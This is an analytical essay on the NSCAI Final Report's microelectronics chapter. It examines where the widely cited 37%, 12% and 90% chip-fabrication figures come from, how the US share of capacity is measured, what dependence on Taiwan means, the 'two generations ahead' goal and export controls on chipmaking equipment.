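# The falling US share of global chip fabrication and the NSCAI Final Report

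## What the commission said about chips, and where the share figures come from

The United States had about 37% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 1990 and about 12% by 2020. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the main US chip industry trade group, and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) published both figures in September 2020. Think tanks and government advisers have since repeated them as evidence that the United States lost control of the hardware that artificial intelligence runs on. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress created in 2018, raised the same concern in its March 2021 Final Report. People often cite the commission together with these figures, but it based its argument mainly on a different number.

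Congress gave the commission a wide brief that, according to NSCAI's *Preface*, included national competitiveness, research investment, the workforce, the risks of military use, ethics and data standards, but not factories. Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was the chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was the vice chair. According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, other members came from Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which buy large numbers of chips for their data centers but do not run fabs. Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021) says the commissioners approved the 756-page report unanimously and submitted it on March 1, 2021.

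NSCAI's *The Final Report* describes AI as a stack of six interdependent elements: talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications and integration. Chips fall under hardware, which Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, named as one of the four areas where they most wanted action. They wrote that microelectronics "power all AI", that the United States no longer made the most sophisticated chips, and that most of those chips came from a single plant across the water from China. They added that they did not want to overstate the danger.

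To show how expensive a supply interruption can be, the commission cited a recent chip shortage that had cost one American carmaker an estimated $2.5 billion. The shortage is decent evidence that missing chips are expensive, but it mostly involved older and simpler chips than the ones AI needs, so it is rather weak evidence about US dependence on others for the most advanced chips.

### How chips are made, and by whom

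*Semiconductors*, a Congressional Research Service (CRS) report (Platzer, Sargent and Sutter 2020), describes how chips are made. Manufacture starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that is usually 300 millimeters across in modern plants. In a factory called a fab, machines build circuits on the wafer's surface through more than 250 photographic and chemical steps, which can take two months. Other plants, often in other countries, then cut the wafer into chips, test them and package them. Estimates in 2020 put the cost of a new fab at $7 billion to $20 billion, and much of the fab could be obsolete after five or six years.

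Fabs differ in their process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. The industry labels nodes in nanometers (14 nm, 7 nm, 5 nm), and each step down packs more transistors into the same area. The leading edge consists of the newest nodes in volume production at a given date, so a fab that never re-equips falls behind it even if its capacity stays the same. By 2020 only TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States could manufacture at 10 nm or below.

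Logic chips, which compute, accounted for 42% of world chip sales in 2019, and memory chips, which store data, accounted for 25%. Sensors, analog chips and other devices made up the rest. The accelerators that train and run AI models are logic chips, although they need a lot of memory beside them.

Intel designs chips and makes them in its own fabs. A fabless company, such as Nvidia, designs and sells chips but pays a foundry, or contract manufacturer, to make them. TSMC, the largest foundry, makes chips for Nvidia. It also makes chips that the American designer Xilinx supplies for F-35 fighter jets, which helps explain why a commission on national security took an interest.

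Because of this division of labor, the United States had a large share of chip sales but a small share of fab capacity. Platzer and colleagues report that American companies took 47% of the $412 billion in world chip sales in 2019, while North America held 11% of the world's fab capacity. American firms earned 62% of all fabless revenue in 2018, and Taiwanese firms earned 73% of foundry revenue. Sales statistics assign revenue to the country of a company's headquarters, while capacity share depends on where the fab is, whoever owns it. An Nvidia chip made in a Taiwanese fab therefore counts as an American sale but uses Taiwanese capacity.

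### The argument of Chapter 13

The commission devoted the thirteenth of its report's sixteen chapters, "Microelectronics", to chips. The chapter is in the half of the report on technological competition. A separate Blueprint for Action sets out detailed steps for government agencies.

The NSCAI Final Report concluded that American leadership in AI depends on leadership in microelectronics, and that the country was losing its edge there. It emphasized that roughly 90% of high-volume, leading-edge chip production would soon come from East Asia. It therefore set the objective that the United States should stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries and revive fabrication at home.

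The NSCAI Final Report makes three recommendations. The executive branch should carry out a national microelectronics strategy. Congress should offer a refundable investment tax credit to companies that build and equip fabs in the United States. The federal government should also spend considerably more on microelectronics research.

That objective does not include capacity share. A country could meet it with a few leading-edge fabs and a small part of the world's total capacity, but not necessarily with a very large number of old fabs. Perhaps that is why neither 37% nor 12% appears in the chapter's main text. The letter by Schmidt and Work also omits both figures.

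The commission did know of the SIA/BCG report. It cites the report in an endnote to the chapter, but for a different finding, the gap between the incentives that the United States and its competitors offer companies to build fabs. Boston Consulting Group attributes 40% to 70% of the extra cost of an American fab to that gap. This finding was more useful to the commission than the falling share because it suggests both why fabs went elsewhere and what could be done about it.

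### The origin of the 90% figure

The commission took its headline number from the October 2020 CRS report by Platzer and colleagues. They had quoted it from Rick Switzer's September 2019 study for the US Air Force's Office of Commercial and Economic Analysis. In the quoted sentence, Switzer predicted that close to 90% of high-volume, leading-edge production "will soon be based" in Taiwan, China and South Korea, and that the US share of world fab capacity would fall to 8% by 2022, from 40% in the 1990s.

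The sentence behind the commission's main number also included a falling American share, with a steeper fall than the one SIA and BCG published a year later, but the chapter uses only the first half of that sentence. The second half, on the US share, proved somewhat too pessimistic by the industry's own count, since the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Winning the Chip Race* (2025) gives a US share of 10% for 2022. Switzer and the SIA may have counted capacity differently, so the comparison is loose.

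The first half is a forecast with no date, and CRS reproduces it without explaining how Switzer arrived at it. Much depends on what "leading-edge" means. Platzer and colleagues use the term for chips at 14 nm and below in one passage, following the US International Trade Commission, and for chips at 7 nm and below in another. In 2019 Intel was still making most of its processors at 14 nm, many of them in US fabs that would count toward the American total only under the wider definition. The 90% figure is plausible under the narrower definition but looks high under the wider one, and the CRS report doesn't make clear which one Switzer meant.

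The same CRS report contains a second figure of almost the same size. In 2019, close to 90% of the world's fab capacity, for chips of every type and age, was outside the United States. This figure is what remains after subtracting North America's 11% share, and it doesn't show who makes the most advanced chips. A reader skimming the report could easily confuse the two figures.

### The trail of the 37% and 12%

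The two share figures come from Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2020), *Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a joint report by the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The SIA's one-page summary of the report, *Turning the Tide for Semiconductor Manufacturing in the U.S* (2020), has a chart showing the US share falling from 37% in 1990 to a projected 10% in 2030, with the 2020 value marked as an estimate. The summary then makes the case for a federal program of $20 billion or $50 billion.

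Congress was considering bills for chip subsidies at the time, and SIA's member companies stood to receive some of the money, so there is good reason to check its figures against another source. Platzer and colleagues, who had no such stake, put the US share at around 40% in 1990 and 11% in 2019, taking the 2019 figure from the market research firm IC Insights. The two sets of figures differ by a few points at the start and end of the period but show a fall of about the same size.

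Within weeks of the Final Report, the conservative think tank American Compass published *A Guide to the Semiconductor Industry* (2021). Its introduction quotes the commission's warning that the United States was "almost entirely reliant on foreign sources" for cutting-edge chips. The next page charts the US share of world capacity, which had fallen by two-thirds since 1990 according to the caption. That matches a drop from 37% to 12%. The warning concerns only the most advanced chips, whereas the chart covers all chips. Readers would naturally take the chart for the commission's evidence, but it was not the evidence the commission used in its chapter.

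*The Great Tech Rivalry*, a comparison of China and the United States published by Harvard's Belfer Center in December 2021, gives both percentages. It lists the commission among the key sources for its discussion of semiconductors, but its footnote to the percentages cites two other documents, a January 2021 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and an April 2019 SIA paper. The SIA paper is 17 months older than the SIA/BCG report, so any share it gives cannot be the SIA/BCG estimate for 2020.

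The figures also reached the White House through the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which in September 2022 sent President Biden its recommendations on how to spend the chip research money that Congress had just approved. The covering letter in PCAST's *Revitalizing the U.S. Semiconductor Ecosystem* (2022) cites the fall in the US share from 37% to 12%, and the footnote in the executive summary credits an SIA factbook from the same year. Neither the letter nor the summary mentions the NSCAI, even though Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was a member of PCAST and is listed as a commissioner in the NSCAI's *Final Report*. Executives of Nvidia and AMD, both fabless companies, led the working group.

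In the same sentence as the share figures, the council told the President that 90% of leading-edge manufacturing "is now done outside the United States", mostly in Asia. This resembles the commission's number but is a different claim. Switzer forecast the share of three named producers, while the council gave the current share of every country except the United States. A leading-edge fab in Europe would therefore raise the council's percentage and lower Switzer's.

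The wording of the 12% changed too. SIA and BCG had estimated capacity, meaning what fabs could process, but the council wrote of the share of semiconductors "manufactured" in the United States, which is output. Platzer and colleagues explain that analysts rely on capacity because companies generally keep their actual output confidential. *Why Experts Are Calling for a New Strategy* (Lowry, 2024), an article for the National Academies, opens by saying that every advanced AI program depends on chips, then states that the United States "today" produces just 12% of all semiconductors. The estimate was four years old by then, and by the SIA's later count the share had already fallen to 10% in 2022.

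## What the 37% and 12% measure

The 37% and 12% are the shares of global chip fabrication capacity located in the US. Varas and colleagues measured capacity as the number of wafers a country's fabs could process in a month if they ran full.

Wafers come in several sizes, so the SIA/BCG report converts capacity to a common unit, the 8-inch (200 mm) wafer. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so a fab that can process 40,000 of the larger wafers a month counts as having a capacity of 90,000 8-inch wafers. The report leaves out wafers smaller than 8 inches and any capacity below 5,000 wafers a month.

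Capacity is counted in wafers, regardless of which chips a fab makes. Varas and colleagues estimate that a fab for 5 nm processors with a capacity of 35,000 12-inch wafers a month costs about $20 billion to build. A fab for 65 nm power chips costs about $5 billion but adds slightly more to a country's capacity share, because it can process 40,000 wafers a month.

### Sales, ownership and value

The SIA/BCG report also says that American companies have consistently taken 45% to 50% of world chip sales over the past 30 years. That looks too high for the start of the period. Dataquest's *Semiconductor Industry Insights* (1990) puts American companies at 35% of open-market sales in 1989, or about 40% including the chips that firms such as IBM made for their own use. Linden, Brown and Appleyard (2003), in *The Semiconductor Industry's Role in the Net World Order*, found that American firms had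 recovered to almost half of sales among the top 40 suppliers by the end of the 1990s, and that nearly all of the gain came from Intel. American companies therefore gained sales share in the 1990s, while the country's share of capacity halved by the SIA/BCG count.

Counting capacity by owner instead of location gives yet another figure. An undated post on SemiWiki, a chip industry site, put 15% of fab capacity in North America but 28% under North American owners. The gap can be wider elsewhere. Varas and colleagues reported in 2020 that multinationals owned 75% of the capacity in China. By September 2025 Chinese companies owned most of it, according to *The chip landscape*, a study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The two studies may classify owners differently, but a change in ownership alone would not affect China's share of capacity by location.

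A share of output value would give more weight to expensive chips. The official American series, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Global share of value added for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026), comes closest to this. It measures gross output minus the cost of energy, materials and services, but it covers circuit boards and other electronic components as well as chips.

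### The arithmetic of the decline

A country's capacity share falls whenever its capacity grows more slowly than the world's. Between 1990 and 2020, by the SIA/BCG count, American capacity grew 7.2% a year and world capacity 11.4%. The share in 2020 should therefore be

37% × (1.072 ÷ 1.114)^30 ≈ 11.7%

which rounds to the published 12%. Over the 30 years American capacity rose about eightfold and world capacity about 25-fold. To keep its 37%, the United States would have needed roughly three times the capacity it had in 2020.

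The report also gives growth rates for each decade. The table below applies them in turn and compares the result with the shares in the report's chart.

| Period | US growth per year | World growth per year | US share at end, calculated | US share at end, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 12.8% | 20.2% | 19.6% | 19% |
| 2000–2010 | 5.0% | 9.6% | 12.8% | 13% |
| 2010–2020 | 4.0% | 4.9% | 11.7% | 12% |

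The figures agree to within a percentage point. The United States lost 18 of the 25 points in the 1990s, six in the 2000s and one in the 2010s. By this count the share was nearly flat for the ten years to 2020, though people who cite the pair of numbers often give the impression that it was still falling steadily.

The report's figures for new capacity fit this pattern. From 2010 to 2020 the United States built 10% of the world's additional capacity, slightly less than its existing share, so its share fell slowly. Only 6% of the capacity under development in 2020 was in the United States, which is the report's better evidence of a continuing problem.

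### The 1990 baseline

Most of the measured fall comes from the first decade, so its size depends heavily on which fabs the 1990 figure includes. Eight-inch wafers were then the largest in general use, and Dataquest described wafers of that time as typically 3 to 8 inches across. SIA and BCG left out fabs using smaller wafers than that eight-inch size, so they compared the whole modern industry in 2020 with only the newest part of it in 1990.

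Neither SIA nor BCG has said which fabs made up that part, but their numbers allow a rough estimate of its size. Varas and colleagues expected world capacity to grow by 56%, or about 10 million wafers a month, between 2020 and 2030. That implies a capacity of about 18 million in 2020 and, after dividing by 25, about 700,000 in 1990. The American 37% would then be about 260,000 wafers a month. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are now planning single memory fabs that will each process more than that, 330,000 to 450,000 a month in the same 8-inch units, according to the OECD.

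The figures for other regions in the 1990 count suggest that the count was not a representative sample. Dataquest estimated the value of chips made in each region in 1989, regardless of the producer's nationality, including chips that companies made for their own use.

| Region | Share of capacity, 1990 (SIA/BCG) | Share of output value, 1989 (Dataquest) |
|---|---|---|
| United States (Dataquest: North America) | 37% | 36.0% |
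| Europe | 44% | 11.2% |
| Japan | 19% | 48.6% |
| Rest of the world | 0% | 4.2% |

Some gap between the columns is normal because capacity and output value are different measures, but that seems unlikely to explain a European share four times as large in one column as in the other. The SIA/BCG count also leaves no share for South Korea, although Samsung sold $935 million of memory chips in 1989 and ranked seventh in the world in its main memory category.

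Most of the published criticism has come from Europe, where the 44% figure for Europe's own share in 1990 has been cited. Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, wrote in the *Financial Times* that Europe's share had fallen from 44% in 1990 to around 10%, at a time when Intel wanted European governments to subsidize its fabs. Van Gerven, in *Europe's glorious semiconductor past doesn't exist*, traced the figure to the SIA/BCG report and replied that this decline "never happened". The 37% figure for the US comes from the same column of the same chart as Europe's 44%.

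In a later SIA and BCG report, *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues (2024) concede that leaving out smaller wafers "significantly influenced" the regional shares for the 1990s. They kept the method for consistency and because wafers of 8 inches or more make up 80% to 90% of capacity today. In an endnote, they say that counting smaller wafers leads to "substantially equivalent historical trends" but different percentages for individual years, which the note doesn't give.

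The reply seems broadly right for the United States. Dataquest's 36.0% is almost the same as the SIA/BCG figure, and the Congressional Research Service estimated around 40% for 1990. A separate count of capacity by the European Semiconductor Industry Association (ESIA), a trade body with its own interest in subsidies, puts the American share at 26.1% in 1995 and 12.6% in 2015, according to Evertiq's *Trends in worldwide semiconductor production capacity*, and at 10.6% in 2020, according to eeNews Europe's *Europe down to 7.2% of global chip production*. A fall of about two-thirds since 1990 is well supported. The reply is much weaker for Europe and Japan. ESIA gives Japan 40.2% of capacity in 1995, which is hard to reconcile with 19% in 1990 because Japan was already losing share during that period.

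The American figure may be close to the other estimates partly by luck, since the figures next to it are far off. The growth rates are less reliable than the share. World capacity on large wafers grew 20.2% a year in the 1990s partly because companies were switching from smaller wafers to 8-inch ones, and a fab that switched would look like new capacity. The eightfold American increase has the same flaw, so it overstates how much the country's total capacity grew.

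Starting in 1990 also leaves out an earlier fall. Dataquest put North America's share of output value at 49.8% in 1984, so the region lost almost 14 points in five years, mainly to Japan.

### Why the share fell

The SIA/BCG report argues that American capacity kept growing while Asian capacity grew faster, and that American chip companies did not go through a wave of closures and offshoring. The growth figures can't fully rule out such a wave, because a company that closed a 6-inch fab in Texas and opened an 8-inch one in Singapore would show up only as growth in Singapore.

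Part of the fall reflects a wider decline in the US share of all manufacturing, which went from 25–30% of value added in the 1990s to 17% in 2018. That is a drop of roughly a third, while the US share of chip capacity fell by two-thirds, so the wider decline leaves much of the fall in chips unexplained.

Varas and colleagues point first to the governments of Taiwan, South Korea and China, which treated chips as a strategic industry and offered grants, tax credits and other incentives that made fabs cheaper to build and run there. Fabs also tend to attract more fabs because suppliers and trained workers gather around them, and Varas and colleagues expect this to reinforce any early lead.

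The second cause is the fabless model. Foundries spread the cost of a fab over many customers, and many American firms stopped building their own. By 2020 dedicated foundries had 38% of world capacity, but only 7% of that was in the United States. Among companies that both design and make their chips, the US share of capacity was 14%. According to Linden and colleagues, the fabless model became possible because more products could use CMOS, the industry's most common manufacturing process, and foundries caught up with the best integrated producers at running it. By 1998 Qualcomm had reached about $1 billion in chip sales without owning a fab.

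Both causes are plausible, but they fit the later decades better than the 1990s, when most of the measured fall happened. Linden and colleagues put fabless companies at only about 10% of chip sales at the end of that decade. Companies with fabs also sent some work to foundries, so the effect on capacity was probably larger than 10%, but it can hardly explain why the American share halved.

The evidence on incentives is also mostly recent. SIA and BCG compared the incentives on offer around 2020, which are weak evidence of why a company chose Taiwan over Texas in 1995. They also surveyed SIA members, but only six respondents rated the competing countries.

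The National Research Council's *Dispelling the Manufacturing Myth* (1992) concluded instead that companies chose fab sites more for access to markets and skilled workers than for low costs, and that government incentives were not typically decisive. Its main example is Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker that built a microprocessor fab in South Queensferry, Scotland. Digital ranked grants fourth among its reasons, behind skilled people, infrastructure and access to the European market, although the grants covered an estimated 15% of the initial investment.

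The Council had no rigorous cost data and relied largely on conversations with American firms. It also expected the United States to become more attractive for fabs during the 1990s, but the US share still fell. Its more careful claim, that incentives can settle the choice between sites that already have the workers, infrastructure and market access, holds up better. Taiwan and South Korea acquired these over the following decades, so incentives may well have mattered more in 2020 than in 1990.

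### What American fabs make

The 12% is an average over different products. Varas and colleagues put the American share of capacity at 4% for memory, 12% for logic, and 30% for discrete, analog and optoelectronic chips, which handle power, signals and light. They expected logic and memory to account for 90% of the growth in capacity over the next decade, so the United States was strongest in the part of the industry they expected to grow least.

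AI depends mostly on advanced logic, and here the two SIA/BCG reports seem to contradict each other. The 2020 report gives the United States 28% of world capacity at "10 nanometers or below", more than twice its overall share. The 2024 report gives it 0% of advanced logic capacity in 2022, but the difference does not necessarily mean that a large American fab closed in between.

The difference comes mainly from whether 10 nm is included. American Compass noted that Intel was then at 10 nm, two generations behind TSMC's 5 nm. A category of "10 nm or below" therefore includes Intel's American fabs. Varadarajan and colleagues define advanced logic as anything newer than 10 nm, which excludes those fabs and leaves TSMC and Samsung.

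*Applied Economics in US Manufacturing*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the United States 43% of capacity between 10 and 22 nm in 2019 but little or none at "10 nm or less". The boundary is unclear because both bands include 10 nm, and NIST's source presumably counted Intel's fabs in the 10 to 22 nm band.

The shares also depend on which products are counted. The 28% covers all capacity at the stated nodes, while the 0% covers only logic. Memory makes little difference at 10 nm and below, but it dominates slightly older nodes, so comparing those by node alone mostly shows where the memory fabs are. The OECD found that nearly 80% of South Korea's capacity is between 6 and 22 nm, mainly because of memory. When it counted only logic below 20 nm, the United States ranked second in September 2025, with 0.84 million wafers a month against Taiwan's 1.55 million.

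All of these shares are based on imperfect records. Both SIA/BCG reports use a database from the trade association SEMI that lists one node per fab. The OECD says this is often the most advanced node the fab can run, so counts by node tend to overstate the newest capacity. The database also differs from what companies publish. For example, it doesn't list the 4, 5 and 7 nm processes that Samsung's foundry business advertises.

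The 0% figure is more relevant to AI than the 28%. The accelerators in data centers use 3, 4 and 5 nm processes, according to the OECD, and Intel's 10 nm fabs could not have produced replacements. The 28% better describes the country's ability to make processors for ordinary computers and servers, which would also matter in a crisis.

### The latest count

The US share of 10% in 2022 was about 1.1 million 12-inch wafers a month, according to Varadarajan and colleagues. The market research firm Yole Group still put the share at about 10% in mid-2025, in an analysis that SemiWiki reproduced. The true share may be a little lower, because Chinese companies have reasons not to disclose their fabs and the OECD thinks China's capacity is probably larger than the records show.

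For foundries alone, Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026* reports that the American share is still falling as China expands. None of these counts includes unfinished fabs. *The Chip Landscape* (Kotasthane, 2025), a summary of the OECD study, reports that American capacity under construction or planned equaled 81% of capacity already in production, the highest ratio among the major producers.

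## From a falling share to dependence on Taiwan and the two-generation goal

A country's share of world capacity is a poor guide to whether it could still get AI chips if Taiwan's fabs stopped shipping them. The commission worried mostly about Taiwan. Its argument, in Chapter 13 and in the letter by Schmidt and Work, has five steps:

1. Progress in AI depends on computing power.
2. Computing power depends on leading-edge chips.
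3. Fabs in East Asia, above all in Taiwan, make almost all of those chips.
4. A hostile government or a natural disaster could cut off the supply.
5. An adversary that cut off the supply, or overtook the United States in chips over the long run, could gain the upper hand "in every domain of warfare".

The evidence is strong for the concentration of advanced chipmaking in Taiwan and much weaker for the conclusion about war.

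### Why AI needs advanced chips

McLellan's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reproduces the assessments behind the chapter. The commission attributed the last decade of progress in machine learning to exponential increases in computing power. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt founded after the commission, made the same claim in its *National Action Plan for U.S. Advantage in Advanced Compute and Microelectronics* (2023). It added that such growth is no longer assured because chipmakers are running into physical limits.

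But better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so a lab with few chips may trail by less than you would expect from its hardware. A shortage may also limit the use of AI more than research. American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes Chinese labs as short of the computing power they need to serve their models to the global public.

Newer nodes are denser and generally use less electricity per calculation. A developer can partly make up for older chips by buying more of them, but then spends more on power and equipment. A small loss of performance seems tolerable. Allen (2025) notes that after the first US controls on AI chips, Nvidia sold Chinese customers slightly slower versions that the Commerce Department judged "nearly comparable" for training models.

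AI accelerators have also tended to use a node slightly behind the newest one. Nvidia's Blackwell uses a 4 nm-class process, although TSMC has made 3 nm chips since 2022. In October 2026, *Microsoft Maia 300 leads 2nm race, TSMC's US strategy shifts* (Chang, 2026) still described Microsoft's accelerator as an early adopter of 2 nm. A country could therefore make most of the accelerators in use today without the newest node.

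The commission expected future gains to come increasingly from packaging, such as stacking chips or joining different ones in a single unit, as making transistors smaller brought less improvement. If that is right, a country needs advanced packaging plants as well as advanced fabs.

### Share and concentration

Hardly anyone disputes that a few places make nearly all advanced logic chips. Hunt and Zwetsloot, in *Consolidation in the Semiconductor Supply Chain Poses Risks of Future Disruptions*, found that most of the chip supply chain is in the United States and allied countries, but that leading-edge logic production has consolidated in regions more exposed to disasters and political conflict. According to a press investigation summarized by SemiWiki, Taiwan alone makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips. This is a stronger claim than the commission's, whose 90% figure covered Taiwan,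 China and South Korea together.

None of this follows from the fall in the US share from 37% to 12%. A country could lead the world with 37% of capacity and still depend on Taiwan for every AI accelerator, if all its fabs made 28 nm chips or older. One with 12% of world capacity, all at the leading edge, might not depend on Taiwan at all.

The second country would need far less than 12% of global capacity. *TSMC's 2nm Production Is In Full Swing* (Sohail, 2026) reports that one TSMC plant had reached 20,000 2 nm wafers a month by July 2026. Based on the SIA's figures, the world's fabs could process about 11 million 12-inch wafers a month in 2022, so a plant of that size would add less than 0.2 percentage points to a country's share.

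China somewhat resembles the first country. In testimony to a congressional commission on China, Stewart (2025) said that China leads global production of chips at 28 nm and larger, but that its foundries cannot match TSMC's accelerators. Stewart added that the older capacity still matters because nearly every product with an advanced chip needs older ones too. The second country in the thought experiment could make accelerators but lack the cheap chips that manage their power supply. Overall share is relevant to that problem, but it was not the NSCAI's main concern.

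### How the supply could fail

Schmidt and Work wrote that the vast majority of cutting-edge chips came from "a single plant" with "just 110 miles of water" between it and China. In early 2021 that was nearly true of TSMC's 5 nm chips, which came from one site in Tainan. *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (Shilov, 2026) describes how TSMC has since spread its newest node over several fabs. Having several fabs helps if one site has a fire or loses power, but does little against a blockade of the island.

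Natural hazards are the less worrying risk of depending on Taiwan. A drought in spring 2021 drew attention to how much water fabs need. The Taipei Times (2021) cites a US government estimate that a typical fab uses two to five million gallons a day, and puts TSMC's daily use at 156,000 tonnes (about 41 million gallons). The US-Taiwan Business Council's *U.S., Taiwan, and Semiconductors* reports that Taiwanese firms were concerned about water and power but said they could handle almost any disruption except armed conflict. Companies have reason to reassure their customers, so their confidence is weak evidence.

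People often argue that China would be deterred from blockading Taiwan because it would suffer too, a deterrent known as Taiwan's "silicon shield". World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk* cites a 2022 SIA estimate that losing Taiwan's chips could cut US GDP by 11% and China's by 16%. The figures are second-hand and come from an interested party, but their direction is plausible. The deterrent depends on China's leaders putting the economy ahead of taking an island they have vowed to reclaim, and it would weaken as China learned to make more of its own chips.

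Work went further at the launch of the report, saying that the United States was "110 miles away from going two generations ahead to maybe two generations behind" if China absorbed Taiwan. WestExec, a consulting firm, quotes the remark on its website. Work said "two generations behind" probably because Intel was then that far behind TSMC, which China would have controlled.

But China could capture the fabs and still be unable to run them. They depend on foreign machines, spare parts and specialists. The commission expected that denying China parts would degrade its existing fabs by making repairs harder, and the same would presumably apply to any that China seized. More likely, everyone would lose the chips, which would be terrible for the United States but wouldn't give China a lead.

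### From chips to warfare

The armed forces depend on the commercial chip industry. According to the National Academies, Pentagon demand once set the pace of semiconductor innovation, but leading firms today don't seek the Pentagon's business and sometimes avoid it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) notes that defense manufacturers rely on off-the-shelf chips, both leading-edge and old.

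That last point also weakens the commission's conclusion. A cutoff would not disable chips already in aircraft or data centers, and many weapons use chips that fabs outside Taiwan can make. The harm would build over years, as an adversary trained and ran better AI systems on newer hardware. Whether this would decide a war depends on how much AI matters in combat compared with ships, munitions and troop training. A disadvantage in "every domain" is therefore a serious possibility to plan for, but the evidence about chips alone does not establish that it would follow.

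### What "two generations ahead" means

Besides a two-generation lead over potential adversaries, the commission wanted multiple sources of cutting-edge fabrication on American soil.

"Ahead" could refer to designing chips or making them. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) restates the goal as a lead over China in "design and fabrication". However, generations are a poor measure of design, because a designer can use any node that a foundry will sell. In late 2020, Apple and China's Huawei both had 5 nm phone chips from TSMC, so Huawei's designs were not behind by node.

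How far the United States led China in fabrication depends on whether allied firms count. The commission acknowledged in Chapter 13 that Taiwan and South Korea led the United States and that Intel might fall two generations behind. If only American firms count, the country was barely ahead of China, with Intel at 10 nm and SMIC, China's largest foundry, at 14 nm. The lead was comfortable if TSMC and Samsung are included, but most of it was in the places the commission thought were at risk. The goal of "staying" ahead makes more sense with allied firms included, which is perhaps why the commission added the requirement for fabs in the United States.

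Counting generations is difficult. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* explains that nanometer labels sound like the length of a chip's smallest part but are now umbrella terms for successive upgrades. In July 2021, Intel renamed its improved 10 nm process "Intel 7". The new name increased Intel's lead over SMIC's 14 nm process from one named generation to two, although nothing in the fabs had changed.

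SMIC's latest process, N+3, shows the same problem. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone processor and measured the spacing of its finest wires at 32.5 nm, against 36 nm in Intel's newest laptop chips, which puts SMIC ahead of Intel on that measure. Their paper, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, calls the comparison cherry-picked because N+3 only reaches the transistor density of TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* likewise concludes that N+3 doesn't compete with Intel's 18A or TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm. Yet Design & Reuse's *Chinese SMIC Achieves 5 nm Production on N+3 Node Without EUV Tools* (2025) calls N+3 "5 nm-class".

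A better version of the goal would specify what the chips can do, such as how much computing power an adversary can produce in a year. The chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed a new limit on AI chip sales to China that comes closer to this. The limit would be based on the best chip China can make at a commercially relevant scale, rather than on how far a chip lags American technology. The proposal would also cap China's total computing power.

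### Export controls as the other half of the plan

Chapter 13 of the NSCAI report covers how the United States could widen its lead by moving faster, and Chapter 14, *Technology Protection*, covers slowing China. The commission wanted controls to slow China's development of its own chip industry, as well as to stop transfers of sensitive equipment.

It aimed them at lithography, the step in which a machine projects a circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. The older argon fluoride (ArF) immersion machines use 193 nm light, which passes through a film of water to sharpen the image. A fab can still print very fine lines with an immersion machine by patterning the same layer several times, but each extra pass takes time and adds errors.

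The commission asked the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt "presumptive denial" for both EUV and immersion machines, under which officials would refuse export licenses for China by default. The request also covered EUV light sources, mirrors and other specialized components. China had bought 29% of the world's imported chipmaking equipment from 2014 to 2018 and had none of the largest toolmakers, so denial looked likely to hurt it. The immersion machines were the new part of the request. Van Gerven explains in *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China* that the Dutch government had already let the license for EUV exports lapse in 2019.

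The commission was otherwise cautious. It thought controls on AI algorithms would probably fail and warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips could damage American firms. For high-end AI chips it proposed only reporting requirements and limits on uses such as mass surveillance.

The US government went further on chips, restricting sales of AI accelerators to China in October 2022 and widening the rules a year later. It made less progress on immersion machines. Ball (2025) told a House committee that the United States had struggled to bring allied controls into line with its own, and called these machines perhaps the best example. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that toolmakers kept selling China large quantities of equipment just below the most advanced level. SMIC and Huawei use immersion machines for their best chips, so the commission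 seems to have identified the right gap.

Analysts disagree about whether tighter controls would help in the long run. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the controls have "turbocharged" China's efforts to replace American tools and cost US toolmakers revenue they would have spent on research. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, also from CSIS, replies that China set out to end its dependence on foreign tools long before the controls. Both can be true, because controls can make an old ambition more urgent. The practical question is whether China's toolmakers catch up sooner than they otherwise would have. SMIC has reached N+3 without EUV, so the controls have not stopped its progress.

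### The lead in late 2026

The table compares the newest process in volume production at each location with SMIC's N+3. It treats 7, 5, 3 and 2 nm as successive generations and N4 as a refinement of 5 nm.

| Producer and location | Newest node in volume | Lead if N+3 is 7 nm-class | Lead if N+3 is 5 nm-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Taiwan | N2 (2 nm) | 3 | 2 |
| Samsung, South Korea | 2 nm | 3 | 2 |
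| Intel, United States | 18A ("1.8 nm") | 3 | 2 |
| TSMC, Arizona | N4 (4 nm) | 1 | 0 |

Intel's entry relies on the company's own label for 18A. If 18A is closer to TSMC's 3 nm, Intel's lead shrinks by one generation, but the two-generation lead still holds when allied fabs are included. Either way, Intel is in a much stronger position than in 2024, when it made none of the most advanced chips, according to American Affairs' *How Intel's Innovation Problem Became a National Security Crisis*.

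The commission's requirement for multiple domestic sources of cutting-edge chips is less clearly met. Intel is one source, but TSMC's Arizona fab is two generations behind TSMC's newest process, so it counts as a second only if "cutting-edge" is defined fairly loosely.

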